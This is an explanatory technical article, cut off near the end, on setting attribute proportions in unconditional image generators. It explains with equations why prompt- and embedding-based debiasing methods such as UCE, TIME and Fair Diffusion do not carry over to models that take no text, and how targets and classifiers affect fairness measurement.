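# Debiasing generative models that take no text: why text-based methods do not carry over and what can be used instead

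## Unconditional generators and the task of setting attribute proportions

A generative model is a neural network that produces new examples of the kind it was trained on, such as new faces after training on photographs of faces. Most people know conditional models, where the output depends on a prompt or label from the user. An unconditional model has no such input. It takes random noise (a diffusion model also takes the current noise level) and returns a sample. A thousand runs with fresh noise give a thousand different faces, and nobody has chosen how many of them look male, look old, or wear glasses.

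An attribute is a property like these whose frequency somebody wants to control. In this literature, debiasing means bringing those frequencies to chosen values. For gender, race and age, researchers nearly always mean perceived attributes, which a viewer or a classifier infers from the picture. Perera and Patel (2023), in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, explain that they do so because gender and race depend on social factors as well as appearance. A generated face also belongs to no real person, so it has no true gender, race or age to compare with the perceived one.

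People use unconditional models to synthesise faces, to enlarge the training sets of other systems, and to produce material for simulation, including simulated behaviour for robots. Any skew in the samples carries over to the systems that use them. Perera and Patel trained a face diffusion model on 28,760 photographs, 57% of people labelled White and 43% of people labelled Black. Their classifier labelled 66% of the generated faces as White. It was 97% accurate on real faces, so its errors alone probably don't explain the gap. Adding these samples to the original collection would make it less balanced. Other face models are more skewed. In *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, Luan, Ng and Ling (2026) sorted the output of a diffusion model trained on the Flickr collection FFHQ into four racial groups. By their figures, 56% of the faces would have to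 change group for the four groups to be equal in size.

In *Balancing Act*, Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024) trained a race classifier on 10,000 images of white people and 1,000 of Black people. It classified about 99.9% of white men and 70% of Black men correctly. When they added 9,000 generated faces of Black people to the training set, accuracy rose to 91% for Black men and fell to 98% for white men. Because they created the imbalance deliberately, the experiment is little evidence of how often classifiers fail this badly. It does suggest that a generator with adjustable proportions can repair such a failure, while one with the same skew as the training set would have helped little.

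### From noise to an image

The older design is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two networks train against each other. A generator $G$ turns a vector $z$ of random numbers, the latent vector, into an image $G(z)$, while a discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real photographs. After training, only the generator is needed. To make a face, one draws $z$ from a normal distribution and runs $G$ once. The share of men in the output is the probability that $z$ lands in the part of the latent space that $G$ turns into images of men. A GAN provides no way to calculate how probable a given face is because, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains, it defines its distribution only through sampling.

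A diffusion model takes many small steps instead of one large one. Its training starts from a real image $x_0$ and spoils it with noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $t$ counts noise levels from 0 to $T$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to nearly 0, so $x_T$ is almost pure noise. The network receives only $x_t$ and $t$ and estimates the noise as $\epsilon(x_t, t)$. Training uses no labels and reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the noise that was added.

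This noise predictor turns out to contain two other quantities, and most of the methods for changing proportions rely on one or the other. One is the score, the gradient of the log density of the noisy images:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) \approx -\frac{\epsilon(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The score is a direction in the space of images. A small move along it makes the noisy image more probable, faster than a move of the same size in any other direction. The other quantity is the clean-image estimate, which comes from solving the noising formula for $x_0$ with the guess in place of the true noise:

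$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Statisticians call the relation between the score and this estimate Tweedie's formula, so the estimate is also known as the Tweedie estimate. It is an average over all the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$. The estimate is sharp near the end of sampling, when few candidates remain, but near the beginning it blends many different faces into a blur. Errors in the predicted noise are also amplified early on. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$, they enter the estimate multiplied by about ten. d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026) point out in *Debias Anything* that the coarse content of a sample, including gender, takes shape in this same early phase, when the estimate is too blurry for an ordinary image classifier to judge reliably.

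Sampling runs the noising backwards. One draws $x_T$ from a normal distribution and then, for each $t$ from $T$ down to 1:

1. runs the network to get $\epsilon(x_t, t)$;
2. computes the clean-image estimate $\hat{x}_0$;
3. puts noise back, at a slightly lower level, by applying the noising formula for level $t-1$ with $\hat{x}_0$ as the clean image and $\epsilon(x_t, t)$ as the noise. The result is $x_{t-1}$.

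This version of the loop, called DDIM, is deterministic after the first draw, so the starting noise determines the whole image, much as $z$ does in a GAN. The earlier DDPM sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step and, according to Lai and colleagues, typically needs 1,000 steps. Flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion, learns a velocity that carries noise to data and poses the same problem of setting attribute proportions.

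The network inside the loop is often a U-Net. Its first half processes the noisy image at progressively lower resolution, its second half restores the full size, and side connections copy detail from the first half to the second. The values in the narrowest layer are called the bottleneck activations, or h-space. According to *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), these activations determine most of the picture's high-level content over the whole run, but not all of it. The side connections account for the rest, since, as *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) notes, some information never passes through the bottleneck. The network computes these activations anyway, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. Models built on a transformer have no bottleneck, and d'Audiffret and colleagues suggest using the values in one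 of the middle blocks instead.

The word "latent" has several meanings. In a GAN, it refers to the input vector. Some papers use it for h-space. In "latent diffusion", it refers to a compressed version of the image, perhaps 64 by 64 values in four channels. The whole denoising loop runs on this compressed version, and a decoder then expands the result to full size. An unconditional model can work in such a compressed space or directly on pixels.

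### What a text-to-image model has in addition

A text-conditional diffusion model runs the same loop with a different predictor, $\epsilon(x_t, t, c)$, where the extra input $c$ is the prompt in numerical form. A separate language network, called a text encoder, produces $c$ by turning the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word or word fragment (*From Noise to Nuance*, 2024).

The vectors reach the picture through cross-attention layers inside the U-Net. In each of them the image features at every location supply a query, and the text vectors supply keys and values, in the account that *Separate-and-Enhance* (2023) gives of Stable Diffusion, the widely used open text-to-image model. In matrix form:

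$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. In plain terms, each patch of the image compares itself with every word and takes in a mixture of the words' vectors, with more weight on those that match. The patch where a face is forming can thus take in a good deal of "elderly". This form of conditioning goes back to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which tested it on a model with 1.45 billion parameters.

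Classifier-free guidance then strengthens the prompt's effect. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network both with and without the condition: on a random fraction of the training examples they replace $c$ with a null token, a placeholder that carries no information. When sampling, they run the network both ways and exaggerate the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t, t, c) - w\,\epsilon(x_t, t)$$

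At $w = 0$ this is the ordinary conditional prediction. Larger values push the sample further towards whatever distinguishes images that fit the prompt from images in general, and usually reduce variety.

A text-to-image model fed the null token generates samples without a prompt, as an unconditional model does, but it still has the layers that read $c$, and the operator can supply a prompt whenever that helps. An unconditional model lacks those layers and cannot compute $\epsilon(x_t, t, c)$, so only one of the two terms in the formula above is available.

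### The task

Write $p(x)$ for the distribution of samples from the trained model, and $p(a \mid x)$ for the probability that sample $x$ has attribute value $a$. The model's own frequency of that value is

$$p(a) = \int p(a \mid x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

The operator supplies a target distribution $p^*(a)$, for example half men and half women, and wants samples whose attribute frequencies match it. Luan and colleagues use optimal control to solve this problem, given a pretrained model, an "attribute oracle" that assigns attribute values to samples, and a target that may be specified only at sampling time. In practice the oracle is a classifier, so a method matches the target only as measured by that classifier.

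Suppose a batch of ten faces has seven women and three men, and the target is half and half. No single face in it is wrong. The trouble can't be located in the fourth woman or the seventh, and any of them would belong in a perfectly balanced batch. Now try to express the aim as a score for individual faces, $u$ points for a woman and $v$ for a man, and steer the generator towards a high average. With $k$ men in the batch the average is

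$$u + \frac{k}{10}(v - u)$$

which is a straight line in $k$. If $v$ is larger, the best batch has ten men. If $u$ is larger, it has ten women, and if the two are equal every batch is as good as every other. No choice of points makes five the winner. A score that does, such as $-(k-5)^2$, has to take in all ten faces at once. Luan and colleagues make the general point that matching a distribution is a population-level objective, which a reward defined on one sample generally cannot evaluate. This cuts the task off from most work on controlling diffusion models, where the aim is to make each image satisfy some condition.

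"Match" is also ambiguous, because it can apply to the long-run frequency or to every batch. A generator that produces men and women independently and with equal probability is adequate if only the long-run frequency matters, but only about a quarter of its batches of ten will split five–five. Balancing every batch requires a quota, which means that the faces in a batch can no longer be independent of each other.

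Correct proportions are also not enough. A generator that alternated between one picture of a man and one picture of a woman would hit the target exactly and be useless. What the operator presumably wants is for the mix of groups to change while the variety within each group stays as it was:

$$q(x) = \sum_a p^*(a)\,p(x \mid a)$$

Probability theorists call this kind of update Jeffrey's rule, and *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) builds a sampling method on it. The usual metrics are Fairness Discrepancy (FD) for the proportions and Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for the images. The formula seems right as an ideal to method designers and operators, but it can only redistribute what the model already produces. If the model never generates some value, $p(x \mid a)$ is undefined for it. If the model generates a group rarely and badly, using the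 formula to raise that group's share produces more of the same bad images.

### Where an operator can intervene

How much of the generator an operator can reach depends on what its owner has released. A customer of an online service may see nothing but finished images. Someone who has downloaded the weights and the sampling code can reach everything except the data that went into training. There are six places to step in:

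- The finished samples. The operator generates more than necessary, sorts the results with a classifier and keeps them in the wanted proportions. The generator itself stays as it is.
- The input noise, meaning $z$ in a GAN or $x_T$ in a diffusion model. Parihar and colleagues cite several methods that balance a GAN's output by manipulating its latent space. They consider this easier in GANs than in diffusion models, because a GAN's latent space tends to keep different properties of the image apart.
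- The sampling steps, which only diffusion and its relatives have. At each step the operator adds a gradient to the score, so that samples drift towards a wanted property. This is guidance. The gradient can come from one image at a time or from a whole batch, and given the arithmetic of the ten faces, a method that works on single images needs somebody to decide beforehand which image should become what.
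- The activations inside the network, above all those of the bottleneck. The operator changes them while the network runs and leaves the weights alone.
- The weights. Fine-tuning changes the model permanently. It takes more computation than the options above, and a new target may require another round of it.
- The training data, which in practice only the model's makers can change. Balancing the data sounds like the obvious cure, but it may not be sufficient. In *Gaussian Harmony* (2023), a diffusion model trained on faces that were exactly half male and half female still generated more men than women. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) likewise reports shifts in attribute frequency between training set and output, for diffusion models and GANs both.

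## Why text-based debiasing has nothing to act on

Researchers developed most debiasing methods for image generators on text-to-image models, and nearly all of those methods work somewhere along the route from the prompt to the picture. The problem they set out to fix is also about prompts. When Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A photo of a CEO", only 4% of the images contained female figures. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping*, accordingly define fairness one keyword at a time. For every keyword $c$, such as an occupation, all attribute values should be equally frequent:

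$$P(a_i \mid c) = P(a_j \mid c)$$

An unconditional model has no $c$, so a single distribution $p(a)$ replaces the whole family. This makes the goal simpler to state, and there is no prompt like "a male nurse" that a correction could override. But without prompts, text-based methods also have no means of correction. Tracing a prompt through a text-to-image model shows what each method changes, and therefore what is lost.

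### From the wording to the attention layers

The simplest thing to change is the prompt's wording. *DebiasPI* (Bonna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers a newsroom editor who uses a commercial model, DALL-E 3, and cannot retrain it. The editor lists attribute values with a count for each, say ten women and ten men, and sends the list to the model with a headline to illustrate. The model picks a value and draws the picture. A control loop then identifies the value, either by asking the model or by running a separate classifier, and lowers its count by one. Once a count reaches zero, the loop instructs the model to stop drawing people of that kind.

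Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, leave the user's prompt alone and add an instruction of their own. A lookup table lists concepts that tend to come out skewed, such as "firefighter", with phrases to use against the skew. When a prompt matches an entry, the text encoder turns those phrases into vectors $c_e$, and each sampling step uses the noise estimate

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t,t) + s\,\big[\epsilon(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon(x_t,t)\big] + \gamma(x_t,t,c_e)$$

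The terms before $\gamma$ are classifier-free guidance, with $s = 1 + w$. The extra term $\gamma$ pushes towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse, with equal probability. The experiment used 250 images for each of more than 150 occupations. The median share of women was within four percentage points of one half, both among occupations that skewed female in the training data and among those that skewed male.

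Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *FairGen*, also add a term to the noise estimate, but they fit it to the prompt. A language model rewrites "A computer programmer works hard in office" once with a woman and once with a man, and the generator predicts the noise for both versions. The difference between the two predictions is the direction in which to push. (Jiang and colleagues gave the name FairGen to another method, which appeared at the ICCV conference in 2025, while the one by Kang and colleagues appeared at EMNLP. d'Audiffret and colleagues list the ICCV method among those that need text conditioning in the base model, and note that it trains separately for each attribute.)

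Once the prompt has been converted into a list of vectors, a method can change those vectors directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *ITI-GEN* that some attributes, such as skin tone, are hard to put into words. They specify each category with a few dozen reference photographs and learn three tokens to append to the prompt. If $T$ is the original prompt and $S_k$ the learned tokens for category $k$, the generator receives $[T; S_k]$. Training uses CLIP, an encoder that places images and text in one space, to adjust $S_k$ so that the difference between two categories' prompts points in the same direction as the difference between the average positions of their photographs. Although photographs define the attribute, the training produces part of a prompt, so only a generator that reads prompts can use it.

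Li and colleagues place a small linear network after the text encoder. They train it until the vector for "a doctor" lies equally far from those for "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", with a penalty for moving any of them far from its original position. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) removes the attribute from the vector altogether. If the columns of a matrix $A$ are the embeddings of prompts that describe the attribute, the method replaces a text embedding $z$ by

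$$P_0 z = \big(I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top\big)\,z$$

which is the part of $z$ at right angles to all of those prompts. A later relative, *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026), also splits the embedding into orthogonal parts, and balances gender for neutral prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

*LightFair* (2025) fine-tunes the text encoder using small low-rank additions to its weights. In a test of 80 occupations with 500 images each, it found that the more an occupation's text embedding leaned towards the average image of one gender, the more unbalanced the generated images were. The fine-tuning therefore equalises the embedding's distances to the average male and female images. An unconditional model cannot have this source of imbalance, since it generates faces without a text encoder.

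The route ends at the cross-attention layers, where the text vectors act on the image. TIME, a method by Orgad and colleagues, edits the matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values. It takes a vague prompt such as "a pack of roses" and a specific one such as "a pack of blue roses", and changes the matrices so that the vague prompt produces nearly the same keys and values as the specific one. The edit changes 2.2% of the model's parameters and takes about 0.4 seconds. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) develops TIME into a method called UCE, which handles many such edits at once and lets the operator name concepts that should stay as they are.

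Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, leave the weights alone and change what comes out of the layers. From pairs of contrasting prompts they compute a steering vector $s_a$ for every attribute value, layer and step. For each new image they draw a value $a$ at random and replace the layer's output $o$ by

$$o' = (I - UU^\top)\,o + \alpha\, s_a$$

where the columns of $U$ span all the attribute directions. The operation clears whatever attribute signal is already present and then inserts the drawn value. A gate skips the procedure when the prompt itself specifies the attribute. On four text-to-image models, the gap between groups fell by up to 87%.

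### UCE's formula without text

UCE has the most explicit update of these methods, so it is a good place to see exactly what goes missing. Let $W^{\text{old}}$ be one of the key or value matrices. The operator supplies text embeddings $c_i$ of the concepts to edit (the set $E$) and embeddings $c_j$ of the concepts to preserve (the set $P$). For debiasing, the wanted output for a concept such as "doctor" is

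$$v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}\big[c_i + \alpha_1 u_1 + \dots + \alpha_p u_p\big]$$

where $u_1, \dots, u_p$ are the embeddings of attribute words such as "male" and "female", and the numbers $\alpha$ determine how far to shift towards each. The new matrix should bring every edited concept close to its wanted output and leave every preserved concept where it was:

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

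Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives

$$W\Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_j c_j^\top\Big) = \sum_{c_i \in E} v_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^\top$$

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the update:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} v_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_j c_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

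Every term in both brackets contains a text embedding. Without the embeddings, all four sums are empty. The equation before the inversion becomes $W \cdot 0 = 0$, which every matrix satisfies, and the inverse in the last line doesn't exist, so the update is undefined.

One might suspect that this is only a numerical nuisance, and in part it is. Each product $cc^\top$ has rank one, so even with text the bracket has no inverse unless the chosen embeddings span the whole space. TIME avoids the trouble with a term that penalises any change to the weights:

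$$W = \Big(\lambda W^{\text{old}} + \sum_i v_i^* c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

*Empty SPACE* (2026) likewise adds a term to UCE that guarantees that the inverse exists. But with no embeddings, TIME's formula reduces to $\lambda W^{\text{old}}(\lambda I)^{-1} = W^{\text{old}}$. The calculation succeeds but returns the old weights, so the generator is as skewed as before. It also assumes a matrix $W^{\text{old}}$ that takes text embeddings as input, which an unconditional model doesn't have.

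The algebra is not specific to text or diffusion. Gandikota and colleagues present UCE as applicable to any linear projection layer, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) treats it as usable in any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. Unconditional networks contain many linear layers, so in principle one could replace the $c$'s in the formula with image activations. But one would then have to identify which activation vectors represent "woman" and which represent "person". In a text-to-image model, the text encoder provides these vectors, and the vector for "doctor" is the same in every image. Image activations vary from face to face and from step to step, and finding attribute directions among them requires labelled images or an outside model, which makes the method a form of activation editing.

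### One request at a time

The missing layers would matter less if the operator could still obtain samples with a chosen attribute. Fair Diffusion, ITI-GEN, EquiSteer and the FairGen of Kang and colleagues all exploit this ability in some form. To fill a batch they repeat two steps:

1. choose an attribute value $a$ according to the target distribution $p^*(a)$;
2. have the generator produce an image with that value.

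If the generator follows its prompts, the output distribution is $\sum_a p^*(a)\,p(x \mid a)$, the ideal from the previous section. The difficulty with the ten faces doesn't arise, because the gender of each face is chosen by a random draw before the generator produces it. Changing the target to 70:30 means changing the odds of the draw, and Zhang and colleagues note that the proportions of the images follow those of the prompts.

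The recipe draws each image's gender independently, so it leaves the group sizes to chance, as with the batches of ten. For a hundred images with a target of half men and half women, the share of women has a standard deviation of five percentage points. Kang and colleagues therefore replace the random draw with a memory of past outputs. They group similar prompts, record the share of men and women so far in each group, and steer the next image towards whichever gender is underrepresented so far.

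Equal numbers of prompts for women and men can still give unequal results if the model follows some prompts less reliably than others. Suppose prompts for women produce women 90% of the time and prompts for men always produce men. An equal split of prompts then gives 45% women. Prompts can also affect attributes they don't mention. In a test of 100 images per prompt, Gandikota and colleagues found that "a black person" gave 48% men and "a native american person" gave 96%, so balancing race with such prompts would unbalance gender.

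These are defects in a sampler for $p(x \mid a)$. An unconditional model comes with no such sampler at all. Bayes' rule shows which piece is missing:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t \mid a) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t}\log p(a \mid x_t)$$

The left side is the score needed to generate a face with attribute $a$. A text-to-image model approximates it when the prompt mentions $a$, and gives the first term on the right when the prompt is empty. Their difference gives the last term, the classifier gradient that classifier-free guidance amplifies. An unconditional model gives only $\nabla\log p(x_t)$, so the classifier term has to come from somewhere else.

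It is tempting to think that the conditional scores must be inside the model somewhere, since it does generate both men and women. In a sense they are. Differentiating $p(x_t) = \sum_a p(a)\,p(x_t \mid a)$ gives

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) = \sum_a p(a \mid x_t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t \mid a)$$

so the model's score is a weighted average of the scores for the separate groups. Tiwary, Verma and Prathosh (2026), in *Debiasing Diffusion Models via Score Guidance*, build their account of bias on this relation, though they print the weights as $p(a)$, which is right only near the start of sampling, when $x_t$ is still almost pure noise. The network outputs the average and nothing else. Many different pairs of group scores have the same average, and without further information there's no telling which pair is the true one.

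Generating faces and keeping only those with the wanted attribute is a slow workaround. If $p(a)$ is the share of generated faces with attribute $a$, getting one such face takes $1/p(a)$ runs on average, which is two runs for an attribute that half the faces have and a hundred for one that 1% have. This method also needs something outside the generator to recognise the attribute.

UCE, LightFair and Fair Mapping adjust what a neutral prompt means, rather than request a particular gender, until the starting noise leads to women about as often as to men. UCE finds its $\alpha$'s by trial. It generates images for "doctor", counts the men and women with CLIP, shifts the embedding target in proportion to the gap, edits the weights and repeats until the split is within five points of the goal. Over 35 professions, the average deviation from an even split fell from 0.67 to 0.22, which corresponds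 to a split of about 61 to 39. This tuning is closer to what an unconditional model needs, because the user never chooses an attribute, but it works by changing the response to a text vector, and an unconditional model has no such response.

Removing demographic content from the text appears to be a weaker remedy. In the same comparison, the projection method from *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* left an average deviation of 0.55. This figure comes from a paper proposing a competing method, so it may overstate that method's advantage. But it is consistent with the behavior of unconditional models, which receive no text and still generate faces with skewed demographics.

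### Three uses of text

Whether a debiasing method can be used on an unconditional model depends on how the method uses text. Many methods, including DebiasPI, Fair Diffusion and the FairGen of Kang and colleagues, give text to the generator as input. EquiSteer does too, since it gets its steering vectors by running prompts through the generator. UCE and TIME also need text input, because the matrices they edit have an effect only when a text vector passes through them.

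Other methods optimise or adjust the text representation. ITI-GEN learns new tokens, Fair Mapping moves embeddings, and LightFair retrains the encoder that produces them. An unconditional model has no text tokens or embeddings for these methods to change.

Text can also be used only by an outside model, so that the generator never receives it. CLIP can compare any image of a face with the sentence "a person with eyeglasses" because it needs only the image and the sentence. This is the only use of text that carries over to unconditional models, and d'Audiffret and colleagues and Tiwary and colleagues both rely on it to steer them.

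A method may use text in more than one way, so parts of it can still be usable with a model that takes no text, even when the whole method is not. For example, DebiasPI without its prompts becomes a quota system for sorting finished faces. The last column of the table lists such parts. Nobody seems to have tried most of them in this setting, so it is unclear whether they would work well.

| Method | What it changes | What an unconditional model lacks | What could carry over |
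|---|---|---|---|
| DebiasPI, by Bonna and colleagues | Wording of the prompt | Any place to enter a prompt | Counting down quotas |
| Fair Diffusion, by Friedrich and colleagues | Noise estimate, through encoded phrases | Noise estimates that depend on text | Choosing each image's direction at random |
| FairGen, by Kang and colleagues | Noise estimate, through pairs of prompts | Noise estimates that depend on text | Memory of past outputs |
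| ITI-GEN, by Zhang and colleagues | Tokens appended to the prompt | A prompt to append them to | Reference photographs as a definition of the attribute |
| Fair Mapping, by Li and colleagues | Text embeddings | Text embeddings | Very little |
| *LightFair* | Weights of the text encoder | A text encoder | Very little |
| TIME, by Orgad and colleagues | Key and value matrices | Layers that read text, and vectors to feed them | The least-squares formula, with other vectors |
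| UCE, by Gandikota and colleagues | Key and value matrices | Layers that read text, and vectors to feed them | The formula, and the loop of counting and adjusting |
| EquiSteer, by Gaintseva and colleagues | Outputs of the cross-attention layers | Those layers, and contrasting prompts | Clearing attribute directions before adding one |

### A method that falls on both sides

A method from July 2026 shows how finely one sometimes has to cut. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, call it Text Embedding Steering, or TES. It starts from a neutral prompt with embedding $e_0$ and adds a correction $\Delta e$, which it updates while the image is forming. At each active step TES:

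1. computes the clean-image estimate $\hat{x}_0$ and decodes it into an ordinary picture $I_t$;
2. measures with CLIP how well $I_t$ matches a target description such as "a female person" and an opposing one such as "a male person";
3. changes $\Delta e$ in the direction that favours the target.

With $s_{\text{target}}$ and $s_{\text{opp}}$ for the two CLIP similarities and $\tau$ for a temperature, the attribute part of the loss is

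$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}} = -\log\frac{e^{s_{\text{target}}/\tau}}{e^{s_{\text{target}}/\tau} + e^{s_{\text{opp}}/\tau}}$$

Two further terms keep the image close to the original prompt and keep $\Delta e$ small. An automatic procedure assigns each image a target to match the desired distribution. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, with six professions and 100 images for each, TES reduced Fairness Discrepancy for gender from 0.54 to 0.13. For a single pair of groups, that would mean a change from about an 88 to 12 split to about 59 to 41.

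The loss needs a picture and two sentences. An unconditional diffusion model produces clean-image estimates just as a text-to-image model does, so the CLIP signal is available for it too. The trouble starts in the third step, which needs the gradient with respect to $\Delta e$. By the chain rule, and leaving out the decoder, that gradient contains the factor

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_0}{\partial e} = -\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\frac{\partial\, \epsilon(x_t,t,e)}{\partial e}$$

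In an unconditional model, the noise prediction is $\epsilon(x_t,t)$, so there is no text embedding $e$ to differentiate with respect to. The debiasing signal used by text-based methods carries over, but the variable they adjust with it is missing.

Something else has to replace $e$. The noisy image $x_t$ and the bottleneck activations are both candidates, since $\hat{x}_0$ depends on them in any diffusion model with a U-Net. Tiwary and colleagues change the activations using the gradient of a CLIP similarity, so the text version of their method is close to TES, except that it changes the activations instead of $e$. Replacing $e$ probably makes implausible pictures more likely. A text-to-image model has learned from a huge number of captions how pictures should change with the embedding, so a small change to $e$ tends to give another plausible picture. Pixel changes lack this safeguard, and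 a gradient can alter pixels in ways that raise a CLIP score without producing a convincing woman or man.

TES also relies on the clean-image estimate, which is least reliable early on, so Kim and colleagues skip the earliest steps. They find that updates in the early part of the run change the picture coherently, while late ones mostly affect local detail. *LightFair* instead uses the debiased encoder only in the later steps, on the argument that attributes belong to the fine detail that appears late. The two accounts may differ partly because they draw the line between early and late in different places. For perceived gender, Kim and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they varied the timing and looked at the result.

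### The empty prompt

Someone might object that the distinction between models that take text and models that don't is artificial, because Stable Diffusion with a blank prompt produces images from noise alone. On this view, if UCE works on Stable Diffusion, it should also work on an unconditional model.

But a model with a blank prompt keeps its text layers, and the empty string reaches them as a vector like any other. Gandikota and colleagues make use of this when they moderate nudity: they write $c_0$ for the embedding of the empty prompt and redirect the unwanted concept to it. One could equally put $c_0$ in the set of concepts to edit and ask for

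$$v_0^* = W^{\text{old}}\big[c_0 + \alpha_1 u_1 + \dots + \alpha_p u_p\big]$$

All the quantities exist, so UCE could adjust the mix of people who appear when the user types nothing.

None of this helps with a generator that has no text input, because it has not learned to associate words with pictures. A model learns that only from training on pairs of the two. Sharing a text-to-image model's architecture would not change this. Suppose somebody builds an unconditional face model on such an architecture and trains it from scratch with the prompt always blank. It has key and value matrices, and a ready-made text encoder can supply vectors for "male" and "female", so UCE's formula would return a result. But the network has only ever received one text vector, so it has not learned what any other should do to a face. Moving the keys and values towards "female" might change the picture in some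 arbitrary way, but there is no reason to expect it to produce more women.

The same reasoning applies to Friedrich and colleagues' suggestion that Fair Diffusion could go beyond language and take instructions from encoded images. The operator would no longer need to write text, but the generator would still need an input that accepts the encoding and training that gives the encoding a meaning.

### What other papers report about transfer

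Published explanations of why text-based debiasing fails on unconditional models are short and mostly come from papers proposing rival methods. The supplement to *Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, a method that edits bottleneck activations, reports that UCE could not debias an unconditional model "because of its reliance on text embeddings". It gives no numbers from a failed run, but the argument follows from UCE's formula and hardly needs them. The supplement's evidence that its own method works on an unconditional model is slight. It shows eight faces, four of them men, compared with two men in the original set. Tiwary and colleagues give the same reason, reliance on text embeddings, for restricting Fair Diffusion, ITI-GEN, Fair Mapping and LightFair to conditional models.

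Papers on debiasing often summarise such judgements in tables of ticks and crosses, which need careful reading. In the table by d'Audiffret and colleagues, both Fair Diffusion and the classifier-based method of Luan and colleagues get a cross under "arbitrary conditioning". According to the caption, a cross may mean that nobody has applied the method to both kinds of model. Fair Diffusion has an obstacle built into the method, but the method of Luan and colleagues started on unconditional models, so its cross is not evidence against using it on them.

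The corresponding column in the table by Tiwary and colleagues has the same entries for Fair Diffusion and ITI-GEN, and adds crosses for Fair Mapping, TIME and UCE. All of these fit the equations. Other columns are less reliable. The table marks UCE and TIME as not training-free, although both compute their new weights from a formula, without training the generator. In the table by d'Audiffret and colleagues, the self-debiasing method has a cross for arbitrary proportions, although *Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion* includes an example with a target of 70% men and 30% women. D'Audiffret and colleagues describe the actual limitation in their text, which is that the operator can set proportions only for the clusters that the method happens to discover.

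A method's update equation helps show whether it can work without text. If the method changes a prompt, a text embedding or a layer that takes one as input, it cannot run on an unconditional model without modification. It can run if it uses text only within a score that an outside model assigns to the image.

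## Choosing a target, counting attributes and finding the source of the imbalance

Every method for changing attribute proportions needs a target distribution $p^*(a)$ and a way to measure how far the generator is from it. Errors in either can go unnoticed. A skewed generator can look balanced if the classifier used to count its faces mislabels one group more often than another. A generator with good images can score poorly on quality if the metric compares its balanced output with an unbalanced reference set.

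### Three kinds of target

Most papers aim for equal shares, which means the operator must also choose the categories to equalize. Perera and Patel divide age into seven ranges, so equal shares would make 14% of the faces older than 60. With the three classes that Tiwary and colleagues use (young, adult and old), a third of the faces would be old. Nothing about faces makes one scheme more correct than the other. Equal shares can also require a large change in a generator's output. Only 3.4% of the photographs in FFHQ show people over 60, so a model that copied FFHQ's proportions would have to produce such faces about four times as often to reach 14%.

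A target based on population shares matches the proportions in a real group of people, such as the adults of a country or the workers in an occupation. The operator has to specify the population and the year. Official figures are often self-reported, so they may not be comparable with the perceived attributes that a classifier assigns. The target also reproduces any inequality in that population, which is probably appropriate for simulating the pedestrians of a particular city but less clearly so for illustrating a careers brochure.

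If the target is the attribute shares in the training data, the generator meets it by adding no skew of its own. This is a weak standard of fairness because it accepts the composition of the dataset, which may reflect little more than which photographs were easy to gather. It is still useful for diagnosis because it distinguishes an imbalance in the data from one introduced by the model.

*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* shows how the standards relate. It defines bias as an attribute's observed frequency minus its frequency in some ideal distribution. When one subtracts the bias of the training data from the bias of the output, the ideal cancels:

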